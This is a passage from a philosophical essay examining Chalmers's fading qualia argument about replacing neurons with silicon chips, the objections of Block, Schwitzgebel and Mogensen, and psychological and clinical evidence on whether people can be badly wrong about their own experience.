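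Block also doesn't think Data should accept a verdict that he has no experience. At his trial, Data could point out that he has no idea how to find out whether his accusers are conscious either. Block warns against thinking of Data as just a thing that says "Ouch" when someone sticks a pin in him, since Data can also say whether red is closer to purple than blue is to yellow. That requires an internal system with the same complex structure as human colour experience, and anyone who knows that structure from the inside has to take seriously the possibility that Data does too.

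### Two generalizations from the same cases

Most people believe they can tell what they are experiencing, except in special circumstances such as distraction or certain clinical conditions. Chalmers presents this ability as an observed fact about conscious beings and extends it to subjects with silicon parts. But every known case fits both of the principles that Vacchablogga compared in discussing the silicon switch. The general principle covers all rational beings whose functions are unimpaired, while the restricted one covers only those that have always been made of human material. After surgery, only the general principle covers the patient, so the doctor can conclude that she sees red only by using that principle.

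Vacchablogga doubts that there is much evidence that even humans judge their own experiences reliably. The main evidence of what people experience is what they judge and report, so it would be circular to check their judgments against it. Other checks exist, but they are weak. If a person says that she saw only red at noon, and a minute later says that she saw only blue at noon, at least one of her judgments is wrong. If she never contradicts herself like this, that is slight evidence that she is reliable. Her wincing can confirm her report of pain, but only if we already know what wincing indicates. The patient would pass these checks as well as she did before surgery, so they can't favour one principle over the other.

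The restricted principle follows from the general one, so it can't be less probable, even though the general one seems simpler and the restricted one's condition about material looks tacked on. The real rival to the general principle is the claim that the restricted one is true and the general one false. That claim looks arbitrary if material has nothing to do with experience, like the claim that only beings born on Earth can judge their own experiences. But on the biological view, material has a great deal to do with experience. If human experience is a neural state that causes human beliefs about it, that would explain well why such beliefs are reliable in people with neurons and might not be in anyone else.

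Vacchablogga adds that anyone who relies on simplicity here could use it to argue for functionalism directly, without imagining neural replacement. Simplicity may well be a good reason to prefer functionalism, but we had that reason before the patient spoke, and her report doesn't strengthen it.

The other argument for the general principle is that it avoids scepticism about oneself. If the principle is false, some rational beings could be systematically wrong about their experiences because of what they are made of. Humans would then need a reason to think that beings made of neurons are not among them, and Vacchablogga finds no easy answer. Appealing to evolution doesn't help, because a being that judges its experiences correctly would leave no more offspring than a functionally identical being that was always wrong. If nearly all materials support experience, humans are probably not mistaken,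 but nobody knows how to find out what proportion do.

This is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't favour the general principle over the restricted one. A person can trust herself if she assumes that no rational being is systematically wrong about its experiences, but she can also do so on the weaker assumption that human beings aren't. Neither assumption has been proved. Block's account of how experience causes belief explains how the restricted assumption could be true and how people could have knowledge if it is, but it doesn't show from a neutral starting point that the assumption is true.

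The patient can reason in the same way about herself. She cannot seriously doubt that she is seeing red, just as the doctor cannot seriously doubt his own experience, and she may assume that beings with brains like hers are reliable. Perhaps she is entitled to this assumption if he is entitled to his. But her confidence, like Chalmers's after flipping the switch, gives the doctor no further reason to share her assumption.

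Vacchablogga allows that theorists of consciousness may have a practical reason to accept the general principle. All of them except illusionists have to start from what they know of their own experience, and if rejecting the principle really did undermine that knowledge, they could not start without accepting it. The blogger compares them to researchers who can develop a drug only if a certain assumption about its pharmacology is true. The researchers may reasonably work on that assumption, but if it is also their only reason for thinking the drug safe, nobody should feel comfortable taking it. Someone deciding whether to have her neurons replaced would be in a similar position if her only reason for expecting to go on seeing red was that theorists find the principle useful.

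## The argument that a half-replaced subject could not be so mistaken

Chalmers's fading qualia argument relies on the principle that no rational being in good working order is systematically wrong about its own experience. He assumes that a person would say the same things at every stage of the replacement, and asks what would happen to her experience along the way if she were going to lose it. He uses her report as a premise in a reductio (an argument that refutes a supposition by showing that it leads to something unacceptable), not as evidence that her experience has survived.

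### From Robot to Joe

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, surrounded by shouting fans and looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. Robot is his functional isomorph in the same situation, with a chip in place of every neuron. The argument has seven steps:

1. Suppose that Robot has no experience, because silicon is the wrong material.
2. A series of systems leads from Chalmers to Robot, each with one more chip than the last. They are all functional isomorphs, so they all say that the uniforms are bright red.
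3. Experience is rich at the start of the series and absent at the end. Somewhere along the way it either stops suddenly or fades.
4. If it stopped suddenly, replacing one neuron would abolish a whole field of experience. The laws of nature would then contain a brute discontinuity unlike any we know of.
5. If it faded, there would be a system about halfway along, called Joe, who says and judges that he sees bright red while experiencing only a pale pink.
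6. A conscious, rational subject with no impairment is not so badly wrong about his own experience.
7. So experience neither stops nor fades, and the supposition that Robot has none is false.

Joe is wrong about much more than one colour. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble, and where Chalmers has a throbbing headache, Joe has only the mildest twinge. He claims to see many subtly different shades of red, but most of them look the same to him. Chalmers argues that the distinctions between shades would also have to disappear gradually, because if they all vanished together at the last moment, that would be another sudden loss.

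Experience often fades in ordinary life, for instance when someone falls asleep, but the person's functioning changes as well. A drowsy person doesn't insist that he is wide awake and having intense experiences. A dog presumably has a poorer experience of colour than a human, and it is also worse at telling colours apart. Joe can tell apart every wavelength that Chalmers can, yet in the thought experiment his experience doesn't reflect the differences.

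Schwitzgebel doubts that pale pink is a good illustration of fading, since an experience of pink is no less an experience than one of red. Joe's mistake therefore has to be about how intense and varied his experience is, not just its hue. Chalmers accepts that the argument leaves hue open. If chips gradually changed red experiences into blue ones, the people in the middle of the series would still have intense and varied experiences, as they claimed. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the patient has some rich experience when she says "I see red". Chalmers uses a separate argument, based on switching between two circuits, to show that the colour is the same. In 1995 he thought the switching argument was the more powerful one, but according to Mogensen he has since come to think the fading qualia argument is stronger.

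The argument also applies to materials much stranger than silicon. Chalmers starts by replacing the neurons with tiny people, as Cuda did, but then has them take over one another's tasks and keep written records of each component's state, until one person does all the work. If the steps are sound, the system made up of this person and the records also has experiences, though the person need not share them. Chalmers accepts this conclusion, but a reader who finds it incredible has a reason to re-examine the steps.

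### Why it is not a heap argument

A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. If we keep taking grains away, we reach the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Chalmers may seem to make the same mistake by assuming that replacing one neuron can never turn a conscious system into an unconscious one.

He doesn't assume this. He allows, for the sake of argument, that experience could dwindle until one more chip removed the last trace of it. He objects to the cases in the middle, however many steps separate them from Robot. Joe would be implausible even if nobody had described the rest of the series.

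Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved his conclusion. He points out that nobody can even disprove the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being in the world. He compares his thought experiment to Schrödinger's cat, which makes clear what each interpretation of quantum mechanics implies without showing which is right. An opponent can still say that experience stops suddenly, or that Joe is that badly wrong. Chalmers wants to show that either answer is harder to accept than the opponent expected.

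This explains how the argument could change someone's mind even though Joe's report has a likelihood ratio of 1. The doctor thought there was a 60% chance that experience survives when the chips work, and so a 40% chance that it is lost. Chalmers asks him how it would be lost. Suppose that, on reflection, the doctor gives sudden loss a 3% chance and unnoticed fading a 7% chance. These add up to 10%, not 40%, so his opinions are inconsistent and he has to revise something, even though he has learned nothing new about chips or neurons. He could lower his estimate of loss to 10%, raise his estimates for sudden loss or fading, or look for some other way in which experience could end.

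### Whether Joe is healthy

Chalmers acknowledges that some patients deny their own blindness, but says their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe is sensible in conversation and draws normal inferences. His principle covers only unimpaired subjects, and he counts Joe among them because Joe has the same functional organization as Chalmers himself.

Ned Block rejects this diagnosis in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023). As Mogensen reports, Block thinks it natural to say that Joe has a pathology, because the processes he uses to introspect are misfiring completely. Chalmers infers that these processes are healthy from their normal functional organization. Block objects that this begs the question, since the two sides disagree partly about whether normal functional organization is enough for normal introspection.

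In the half-converted hydraulic computer, a new wire has replaced the pipe that used to make it print "Fluid pressure normal". An electrician will find nothing wrong with the wire, but someone who relies on the message to learn about the fluid will say that the gauge is broken. Similarly, Joe's introspection sends and receives all the right signals, but it is failing if its function is to inform him about his experience.

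Chalmers could reply that Block's use of "pathology" makes the principle empty. If a subject counts as impaired whenever he is badly wrong about his experience, then unimpaired subjects are never badly wrong by definition. Block needs some sign of impairment other than the error itself. In Joe's case, he can point out that surgeons have removed half of Joe's neurons. Few doctors would call Joe clearly healthy before they knew whether the replacements did everything that mattered, and on the biological view the replacements may not.

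Block observes, in a passage that Schwitzgebel quotes with approval, that familiar cases provide no precedent for such massive unreliability. But no familiar case involves a half-silicon brain, so we would expect no precedent whether or not Joe could be wrong. Mogensen finds Block's complaint understandable and thinks that Chalmers's assumptions about introspection need to be clearer and better supported. He adds that something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe's case, and that he wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

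### Whom the sceptic should trust

In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel begins by asking whom the argument is meant to persuade. Its audience is people who suspect that silicon can't support experience, since those who already think that Robot is conscious don't need it. Because of that suspicion, they are unmoved when Robot says that it sees bright red. Yet Chalmers asks them to agree that Joe couldn't be badly wrong when he says the same.

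Schwitzgebel numbers the systems from 0 (Chalmers) to N (Robot). If Robot has no experience, suppose that system J, somewhat earlier in the series, has none either. System I comes slightly before J and may still have a trace of experience. The two systems have nearly the same brain and say exactly the same things, so a sceptic who distrusts what J says seems to have no reason to trust what system I says. She could extend her trust in system 0 towards Robot, or her distrust of Robot towards system 0. Schwitzgebel sees nothing in the set-up that favours either direction or shows where she should stop.

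An earlier post by Schwitzgebel (2022) with the same title adapts a criticism that he and David Udell had made of Susan Schneider's "Chip Test". Schneider proposed testing whether a material supports consciousness by replacing a person's neurons with it a piece at a time and checking for losses along the way. Schwitzgebel doubts that changing slowly gives the subject a better chance of noticing a loss. He writes that "gradualness is no assurance against error", and that people sometimes make a mistake more easily when they slide into it.

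He also considers whether it would help if experience always faded early, while the subject still had nearly all her neurons, because the sceptic would then be judging someone much more like an ordinary person than like Robot. But he sees no reason to assume that experience would fade early, or that introspection would detect the fading if it did.

Chalmers does not answer this objection in his 1995 paper, but a remark there suggests a good reply. He says it may be reasonable to suppose that Robot is completely misguided, because "in a sense there is nobody in there to be wrong." The sceptic doubts Robot's report because she doubts that Robot is conscious, not because she thinks it is conscious but introspects badly. Similarly, if a doll with a recorded voice says "I'm cold", we don't conclude that it has misjudged how it feels. Joe, by contrast, is conscious by supposition, and the conscious,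 rational beings we know are at least roughly right about their experiences. The sceptic can therefore consistently distrust Robot and trust Joe. Chalmers also doesn't have to explain why we should trust system I but not J, because he thinks no such pair exists. The pair arises only if we suppose that Robot has no experience, which is what he is trying to refute.

This reply shows that Chalmers is consistent, but it gives the sceptic no reason to accept step 6. If Robot can say and judge that it sees bright red without having any experience, then the process that leads to this judgment doesn't need experience. The same process runs in Joe, and adding a faint experience of pale pink is no reason to expect a different judgment. The good record of human introspection doesn't help, because it fits equally well with Vacchablogga's restricted principle, which doesn't cover Joe. Anyone who seriously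 supposes that Robot has no experience should therefore expect Joe to be wrong about what he experiences.

Schwitzgebel agrees that it would be more elegant to treat every system in the series as conscious and accurate. But the people Chalmers wants to persuade suspect that nature is inelegant in this respect. Schwitzgebel reaches a conclusion similar to Chalmers's without relying on introspection. If the universe contains many behaviourally sophisticated species with very different bodies, he thinks it unlikely that humans are among a lucky few made of the right material for consciousness.

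### Whether Joe's report must be true or false

Block and Schwitzgebel accept that Joe could be badly wrong, but Mogensen tries to defend the biological view without accepting this. He suggests that it may be indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but determinate that he has no other experience. On this view, Joe would not be a conscious subject who sees pale pink and calls it bright red.

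Mogensen starts from a biological theory on which an experience is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, much as water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. The chips exchange the same signals as the neurons did, so the pattern never turns into a different one. But as the chips multiply, it becomes less clear that the pattern is a pattern of *brain* activity. He compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze statue of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze statue of anyone else.

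One account of vagueness, supervaluationism, makes this more exact. On this account, there are many acceptable ways to make a vague term precise. A sentence is true if it comes out true on all of them, false if it comes out false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose that we could reasonably require anything from 30% to 70% of the active material to be neural before we call its activity brain activity. Counting whole percentages only, that gives 41 possible cut-offs. If vivid experience requires brain activity, the results are as follows:

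| Neurons remaining | Cut-offs on which he sees bright red | On which he sees pale pink | On which he sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 31 | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 21 | 0 | 20 |
| 40% | 11 | 0 | 30 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 41 |

With half his neurons replaced, Joe sees bright red on 21 of the 41 cut-offs, and on those his report "I see bright red" is correct. On the other 20 he has no experience, so no cut-off makes him both conscious and mistaken. Because the report is correct on only some cut-offs, it is neither true nor false overall, though some supervaluationists would say that it is true to a degree, here about a half. That degree falls to zero as the surgeons continue, and only in this sense does his experience fade.

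Joe may still insist that he is definitely conscious, which is not true on this account. Mogensen doesn't find this troubling, because anyone who supposes that Robot has no experience already accepts that Robot will insist on the same thing. Joe's mistake also doesn't conflict with the observations behind Chalmers's principle, since we have no uncontroversial examples of beings whose consciousness is indeterminate.

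Nick Bostrom makes a similar-sounding proposal. According to Mogensen, Bostrom suggests that Joe's experience has the same quality as the original but that there is less of it, in the way that there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Mogensen replies that Bostrom still has to say what happens at the end of the series. If the quality never changes, Robot is conscious, and if it stays the same until the last step and then disappears, the loss is sudden after all.

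Many philosophers deny that consciousness can be indeterminate. It seems that there either is or isn't something it is like to be Joe, even if nobody can find out which. Schwitzgebel, who believes in borderline cases, admits that they are difficult or impossible to imagine. Chalmers and Searle both reject them, so Searle, the best-known defender of the biological view, can't use Mogensen's reply.

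Mogensen answers that explicit arguments against borderline cases are few and have serious problems. Life developed from single cells to human beings by small changes, and he finds it hard to believe that a sharp line separates conscious from unconscious life. He also argues that Chalmers can't assume such a line here without argument. If experience is a kind of brain activity, and what counts as brain activity is vague, then we should expect experience to have vague boundaries. This is a fair reply for the biological view, although someone who is sure that consciousness has no borderline cases could treat this implication as an objection to the view.

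### Sudden loss

Supervaluationism doesn't get rid of sudden loss entirely. On each of the 41 cut-offs, some patient sees bright red while the next patient in the series sees nothing. The sentence "somewhere in the series, vivid experience disappears in one step" is therefore true on all of them, even though it isn't true of any particular step that experience disappears there. Epistemicists, who think that vague terms have sharp boundaries that we can't discover, have to go further and accept that experience disappears at a particular step.

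One of Chalmers's two objections to a step like this is that surgeons could make a whole field of experience blink on and off by switching back and forth between a single neuron and its chip. Mogensen notes that some researchers take seriously the hypothesis that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. Nobody would notice the gaps, because there would be no experience during them. If this hypothesis is true, unnoticed blinking is less strange than it sounds.

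The other complaint is that any point at which experience stopped would be arbitrary, whereas Chalmers says that in all known fundamental laws, one magnitude depends continuously on another. Aides offers counterexamples in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*. If someone cuts through a rope one fibre at a time, the vase hanging from it eventually falls and smashes. Light ejects electrons from a metal only if its frequency is above a threshold, although frequency varies continuously. Aides also asks why a pattern in the laws of physics should apply to experience at all, given that Chalmers thinks physics can't explain experience.

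The vase is a weak counterexample to Chalmers, since it passes through every height on its way to the floor. The electron is a better one, because it either leaves the metal or doesn't. But its energy on leaving rises smoothly from zero as the light's frequency passes the threshold, whereas Chalmers objects to an experience that goes from vivid to nothing. Aides's stronger point is that step 6 gives no reason to reject sudden loss. Once experience has gone, no conscious subject is left to be mistaken, so the case against sudden loss depends entirely on step 4.

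Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, argue that a system can change abruptly even when continuous equations govern it, because what matters is often the stable state in which it settles. As Mogensen describes it, their example is an equation for H, the vividness of a person's experience:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

L represents the number of active neurons, on a scale that can go below zero. Vividness, H, stays constant when the right-hand side is 0, which happens at H = 0 and wherever H² = ½(1 ± √(1 + 4L)). The stable vividness is 1 when L is 0, about 0.77 when L is −0.24, and about 0.71 when L is −0.25. If L falls any further, the expression under the square root is negative, so H can stay constant only at 0. Losing one more neuron can therefore make vividness fall from 0.71 towards 0.

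Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this. He also points out that H still passes through every value on its way down, and that without further assumptions we can't say whether it falls quickly or slowly. The equation makes the fall slower when the step that triggers it is smaller. If L ends up only a hundredth as far below −0.25, H stays near 0.71 for about ten times as long.

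The example changes what Chalmers's opponents have to defend, although the loss it gives them isn't truly instantaneous. No patient could settle at half the normal vividness, as Joe is supposed to. A patient would be badly wrong only while her experience was collapsing, and if that took a fraction of a second, her mistake would be much less remarkable than Joe's. But she would still have failed to notice the earlier decline from 1 to 0.71.

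### Fainter and fainter handwriting

Mogensen has his own defence of sudden loss. Suppose he writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over down a page, pressing less hard each time, until the pencil no longer leaves a legible sentence. Although the writing gets fainter, every legible sentence represents the socks as equally bright, and then the representation stops.

He suggests that the patient's experience could end in the same way. An experience represents the world as a certain way, for instance as containing a bright red uniform. Its content is what it represents, and the experience itself is the vehicle, like the pencil marks. Chips could degrade the vehicle while the content stayed the same, until too little of the vehicle was left to have any content. Vivid experience would then disappear in one small step. This wouldn't require a strange new law, since sentences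 also lose their content this way.

Joe might not notice that his experience has degraded, even though a faint sentence is easy to tell from a dark one. Mogensen argues that people usually learn what their experience is like by attending to what it represents. Someone who tries to examine her experience of a blue sky ends up examining the blue of the sky. If it is rare or difficult to notice anything else about an experience, Joe could easily miss a change in the vehicle. He would be right that he was seeing bright red, and he would not be making the extraordinary mistake that Chalmers describes.

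The analogy works best for people who think how an experience feels consists in what it represents, as Chalmers himself has argued in some form. Others may think an experience can feel fainter without representing anything differently. They would have to say that Joe overlooks a real change in how his experience feels, though Mogensen argues that this would also be unsurprising if such changes are so hard to notice.

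### The holism Mogensen needs

So far the surgeons could have been replacing neurons at random. Suppose instead they replace all the neurons that encode visual information and no others. On a simple biological view, Joe would now hear the crowd and feel his headache but see nothing, while insisting that he saw bright red uniforms. He would be conscious and badly mistaken, and Chalmers's argument would work again.

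To avoid this, Mogensen needs what he calls neural holism. On this view, activity in one part of the brain is conscious only as part of a pattern that unites activity across the brain, so replacing the visual neurons can't remove sight and leave hearing untouched. If the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, Joe has all of his original experience, including the bright red. If it doesn't, he has none of it. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is indeterminate whether he has any experience.

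If the pattern still counts as brain activity, then Joe sees red with a visual system made entirely of silicon, and a defender of the biological view has to accept his report as true. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, then it is also indeterminate whether Joe feels his headache, even though the surgeons haven't touched any of the neurons that encode it.

Holism may also seem to imply that people with damage to the visual cortex can't lose their sight while keeping their hearing. Mogensen explains that their case differs from Joe's because their remaining neurons belong to a brain-wide pattern that lacks visual information. In Joe's brain, the chips still supply that information to the rest, so the content of the whole pattern is unchanged.

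Mogensen derives neural holism from the claim that a person's individual experiences are conscious only because they belong to a total experience. This claim would help explain why the sight of the uniforms, the noise and the headache form a single experience, and it fits global workspace theory. Chalmers accepts this holism about experience, with some caveats, so he can't easily object when Mogensen uses it against him.

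Block is more likely to reject holism. He favours a theory much like that of the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, on which activity in a small region at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience. But this activity need not be available to the processes that produce reports. If Lamme is right, even healthy people could have experiences they can't introspect, so step 6 is doubtful for ordinary brains as well as for Joe's. If Chalmers rejects holism, he would need a reason that doesn't also weaken his principle about introspection. Mogensen allows that there may be one, and mentions an argument by Geoffrey Lee against holism that doesn't rely on a local theory like Lamme's.

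## People who sincerely misreport their experience

Chalmers treats it as an observed fact that rational, attentive people are not badly wrong about what they are experiencing. Psychologists and neurologists have studied many people who sincerely say false things about what they see or why they chose something, so we can test his claim against these cases.

Many of these false statements are about the world or the speaker's past, not her present experience. She may take a stranger for a friend, or be wrong about what she experienced a minute ago or why she did something. A person can also be wrong about what her experience is like now. Only this kind of error would be a direct precedent for Joe, Chalmers's half-replaced subject, who is supposed to say that he sees bright red while he experiences pale pink.

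### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed participants the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the fifteen pairs, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants immediately noticed only about 13% of the swaps, and no more than 26% even when suspicions they mentioned later were counted.

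The others explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected woman had, such as her earrings. Their explanations were about as detailed and confident as those for their real choices. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

The participants were wrong about which face they had picked, and so about why they had picked it. They may still have been right about their present experience. A man who looks at the photograph in his hand and says he likes the earrings may well like them. The result would matter more if the patient told the doctor, "I say it's red because I can see that it is." She would then be explaining what caused her report, and people can evidently give such explanations fluently even when they are false.

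### Changes that people miss

*Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction* (Simons and Levin, 1998) describes an experiment in which a man asked pedestrians on a university campus for directions. While they talked, two people carried a door between them, and another man took his place behind it. Eight of the fifteen pedestrians didn't notice and went on giving directions to the new man, a kind of failure called change blindness.

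A pedestrian who misses the swap is wrong about the world, because she thinks she is still talking to the same man. But if someone asked her to describe the man in front of her, she could probably do so correctly. She made her mistake by failing to compare him with the man she had seen a few seconds earlier.

Slow changes are a better comparison for neural replacement, because the surgeons replace only a few neurons at a time. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, found that people often missed a change to a picture if it took about 12 seconds, even when nothing interrupted their view. Frey, Koenig, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Representations during Slow Change Blindness*, found that people who missed a slow change had a precise but brief memory of the last few moments. They also had a longer-lasting memory of the picture,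 but it was too coarse to distinguish one stage of the change from another.

If Joe's experience of red became paler over months of surgery, poor memory could explain why he didn't notice the change, but not why he would still call the experience bright red. Suppose a wall in a photograph turns slowly from red to pink. A viewer who misses the change will still say "pink" when asked what colour the wall is now. Joe would say "bright red" at every stage, so he would be wrong about his present experience as well as about whether it had changed.

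### Colour at the edge of vision

Most people would say they see colour across their whole field of view. Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested this impression with virtual-reality headsets that tracked where the wearer was looking. As participants explored moving scenes of real places, the headset removed the colour from everything except the area around the point they were looking at.

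Participants often failed to notice the loss of colour. According to the review *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, almost a third noticed nothing even when less than 5% of the display was in colour. In a second experiment, participants deliberately attended to the edge of their vision and still missed the loss of colour from a large part of the scene. This makes it harder for Chalmers to attribute these failures to distraction.

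The participants were clearly wrong about the scene. Whether they were also wrong about their experience depends on how the edge of the scene looked to them before and after it lost its colour.

| Edge of the scene before | Edge of the scene after | What they got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looked coloured | Looked grey | They missed a large change in their experience |
| Never looked coloured | Still did not look coloured | They were wrong to think that they saw colour everywhere |
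| Looked coloured | Still looked coloured, because the brain supplied the colour | Only the scene |

Cohen, Botch and Robertson conclude that people's sense of a richly coloured visual world is largely incorrect, which fits the second row best. Haun (2021), in *What is visible across the visual field?*, gives a reason to doubt that interpretation. He built a model that reproduces the basic sensitivity of human vision to contrast and colour at different distances from the centre of gaze, and applied it to photographs of colourful scenes. In the model's representation, the edge and the centre differed little in colourfulness. If human vision works like this, the edge of a normal scene may well look coloured. But the model estimates what information vision can pick up from a coloured scene, so it doesn't show what people experienced in the headset after the colour had gone.

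The review leaves open whether the brain filled in the missing colour. The visual system might constantly reconstruct the edge of the visual field from prior knowledge and what is at the centre, or it might do so only when the information matters for behaviour. If it supplied the colour throughout the experiment, a participant who said everything looked coloured was right about her experience.

There is also evidence that people can judge fairly well how much they see at the edge of their vision. In *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022) asked people how varied the colours were in parts of a display they were barely attending to. Their answers were worse at the edge of vision than at the centre, but their confidence ratings showed that they knew this. However, they were making the same judgment repeatedly, whereas the people in the headsets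 were mostly just looking around.

A person who says that she noticed nothing may also just be cautious. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with about 25,000 people in which an unexpected object appeared while they were busy with another task. Those who denied noticing the object still guessed its colour, shape or position better than chance, and participants as a whole tended to say "no" when they were unsure. Some of the people in the headsets may also have had an inkling that something was different and not mentioned it. The headset study therefore does not establish that healthy people were badly wrong about their present experience, although they may have been.

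### Blind people who say they can see

Patients with Anton syndrome are blind but deny it. Their blindness comes from damage, usually caused by strokes, to the visual cortex or the pathways leading to it on both sides of the brain. Their eyes may be healthy, and *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* notes that the pupils may still react to light. The patients also confabulate, giving false accounts without intending to deceive.

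*Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects while denying she had lost any sight. *Anton syndrome* (Romozzi, Lucioli and colleagues, 2022) describes a man of the same age who claimed he could see. Tests showed defects in every quarter of his visual field. He made no eye contact and didn't blink when something moved suddenly towards his eyes.

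*A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection* (Macpherson, 2010) reproduces conversations between a doctor and a patient, H.S., that Goldenberg and colleagues published in 1995. The doctor hid his face behind a black fan and asked H.S. whether she saw his eyes. She said she did, and that he had a slight tan and a normal haircut, but she wasn't sure whether he wore glasses. When he opened and shut a pair of scissors, she suggested the object might be scissors and admitted she was partly guessing. After he silently hid the scissors under the table, she described the handles at the top and the blades below, and said she was seeing them.

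H.S. could not have seen the scissors through the table, but she may not have been wrong about her experience. The most common explanation is that patients like her have a visual experience, or something similar such as mental imagery, and mistake it for sight. An abnormality in their reasoning then stops them from giving up the mistake. If so, H.S. may have been right that she was having a visual experience and wrong only about where it came from.

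Macpherson thinks it more likely that patients with Anton syndrome have no visual experience at all. She compares them with people who have Charles Bonnet syndrome, who are also blind but have vivid, complex visual hallucinations. In one study, 49 Charles Bonnet patients (82%) said they always knew immediately that what they saw was unreal. Anton patients usually describe vague, blurry experiences, so it is hard to see why these would convince them that they can see when much more vivid hallucinations don't convince most Charles Bonnet patients.

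Macpherson also points out that if H.S. had the experiences she reported, scissors would have appeared to her when she heard them snip, and writing would have become clearer as the doctor asked leading questions about it. A healthy person would find this disturbing and mention it, but H.S. did not. Macpherson suggests that H.S. instead drew on what she heard and already knew, much as she said that the doctor wore a white coat because doctors usually do. Macpherson compares this with split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. When only the hemisphere without language has seen something, these patients often make up explanations for what they do in response to it.

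If Macpherson is right, H.S. reported visual experience when she had none, which is a larger error about present experience than Joe's. H.S. insisted that her sensations were visual and not just mental images. But she recognized that they were unlike normal sight, whereas Joe would notice nothing unusual. Macpherson says that the evidence is not conclusive, and she says only that the patients "seem" to judge that they are having visual experiences.

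### People who say they cannot see

Other patients deny seeing things when there is evidence that they do see them. Chinweuba and Knynenburg (2025), in *"I Cannot See"; Inverse Anton's Syndrome*, report on a man of 46 who insisted that he was blind, although he could walk about unaided and fill in forms. Doctors had diagnosed him with a delusional disorder when he was younger. His behaviour shows only that his brain was using information from his eyes. To conclude that he had visual experiences and was wrong to deny them, his doctors must assume that such experiences accompany this use of information in people like him. That assumption is reasonable for a man with an ordinary brain, but it is in dispute when the brain is made of chips.

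A brain scan doesn't necessarily show whether a sincere report is accurate. *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (Block, 2007) discusses a patient, G.K., whose brain injury prevented him from attending to an object on his left when there was another on his right. In that situation he said he saw no face on the left, yet an area of his brain that responds to faces was almost as active as when he reported seeing one.

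Perhaps G.K. experienced the face without knowing it. Or perhaps activity in that area is not enough for an experience of a face, and either other activity specific to faces or some more general condition for consciousness was missing. Block points out that all these possibilities predict that G.K. will not report a face. The scan therefore doesn't show that G.K. was wrong about his experience.

### Whether Joe is any different

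Chalmers accepts that people who deny their blindness probably have no visual experience and are seriously mistaken about it. But he thinks the comparison with Joe fails because their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired. When the processes that form someone's beliefs are impaired, he says, "anything goes", and the person might even believe he is Napoleon.

Some patients fit this description. *Confusion in Acute Occipital Infarcts* describes a woman who felt around her table for objects but, when asked, denied being blind. She scored 0 out of 30 on a standard cognitive test, both when first tested and before she left hospital. Only eight of the 30 points depend on seeing the page, so blindness alone doesn't explain her score. But she was difficult to engage in the test, so her score may exaggerate how badly she reasoned.

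Denial of blindness need not come from general confusion, though. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* mentions memory loss or confusion as one possible explanation, and a problem with how the brain monitors vision as another. A patient with only the monitoring problem might still reason well about most things. H.S. worked out from the sound that the doctor was holding scissors and admitted she had partly guessed. Macpherson thinks such answers make sense given what the patient already believes, though she doesn't consider the patients completely rational.

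These patients seem most irrational when they keep their belief despite strong evidence against it. Doctors tell them that they are blind, and they find nothing when they reach for objects they claim to see. Joe would never meet such evidence. He would find every object he reached for and name every colour correctly, and no test of his eyesight would suggest a problem. A perfectly rational person in his position would also go on believing that his experience was normal. Joe's good reasoning is therefore weaker evidence that he is right than Chalmers suggests, because Joe has never faced a sign that he is wrong.

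The comparison is closest if the surgeons replace all the visual neurons first, so that on a simple biological view Joe loses only his visual experience. Mogensen notes that people with Anton syndrome are in a similar condition. He says Chalmers must therefore explain why it is much harder to accept that Joe could be blind without noticing than to accept that these patients are. Chalmers would answer that only the patients are impaired, but Block doesn't accept that Joe is healthy.

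Schwitzgebel answers Chalmers by arguing that many people without brain damage already make the same mistake as Joe when they judge how rich their experience is. Some people say they constantly experience a wide and detailed visual field, along with sounds and the feeling of their feet in their shoes. Others say they experience only the few things they are attending to. Schwitzgebel thinks the two sides genuinely disagree, and that people's experiences don't differ enough for both to be right. If so, at least one side is badly wrong about ordinary experience.

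He also suggests how the mistake could arise. A child who opens the refrigerator to check whether the light is on will always find it on. Similarly, someone who asks herself whether she can feel her feet will feel them as soon as she asks, and may wrongly conclude that she felt them all along.

This is a good argument that rational people can be wrong about how much they experience, but it may not cover Joe's simpler mistakes. In the refrigerator example, the person is right about what she feels once she attends to her feet, and wrong about what she felt before. Joe is wrong about his experience of a single red uniform even while he attends to it. He also complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only a twinge. People disagree about whether they feel their shoes all day, but few would accept that they might be this wrong about a headache. Chalmers could therefore accept that people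 can be wrong about the overall richness of their experience and still deny that anyone could be as wrong as Joe.

### Where the comparison stops

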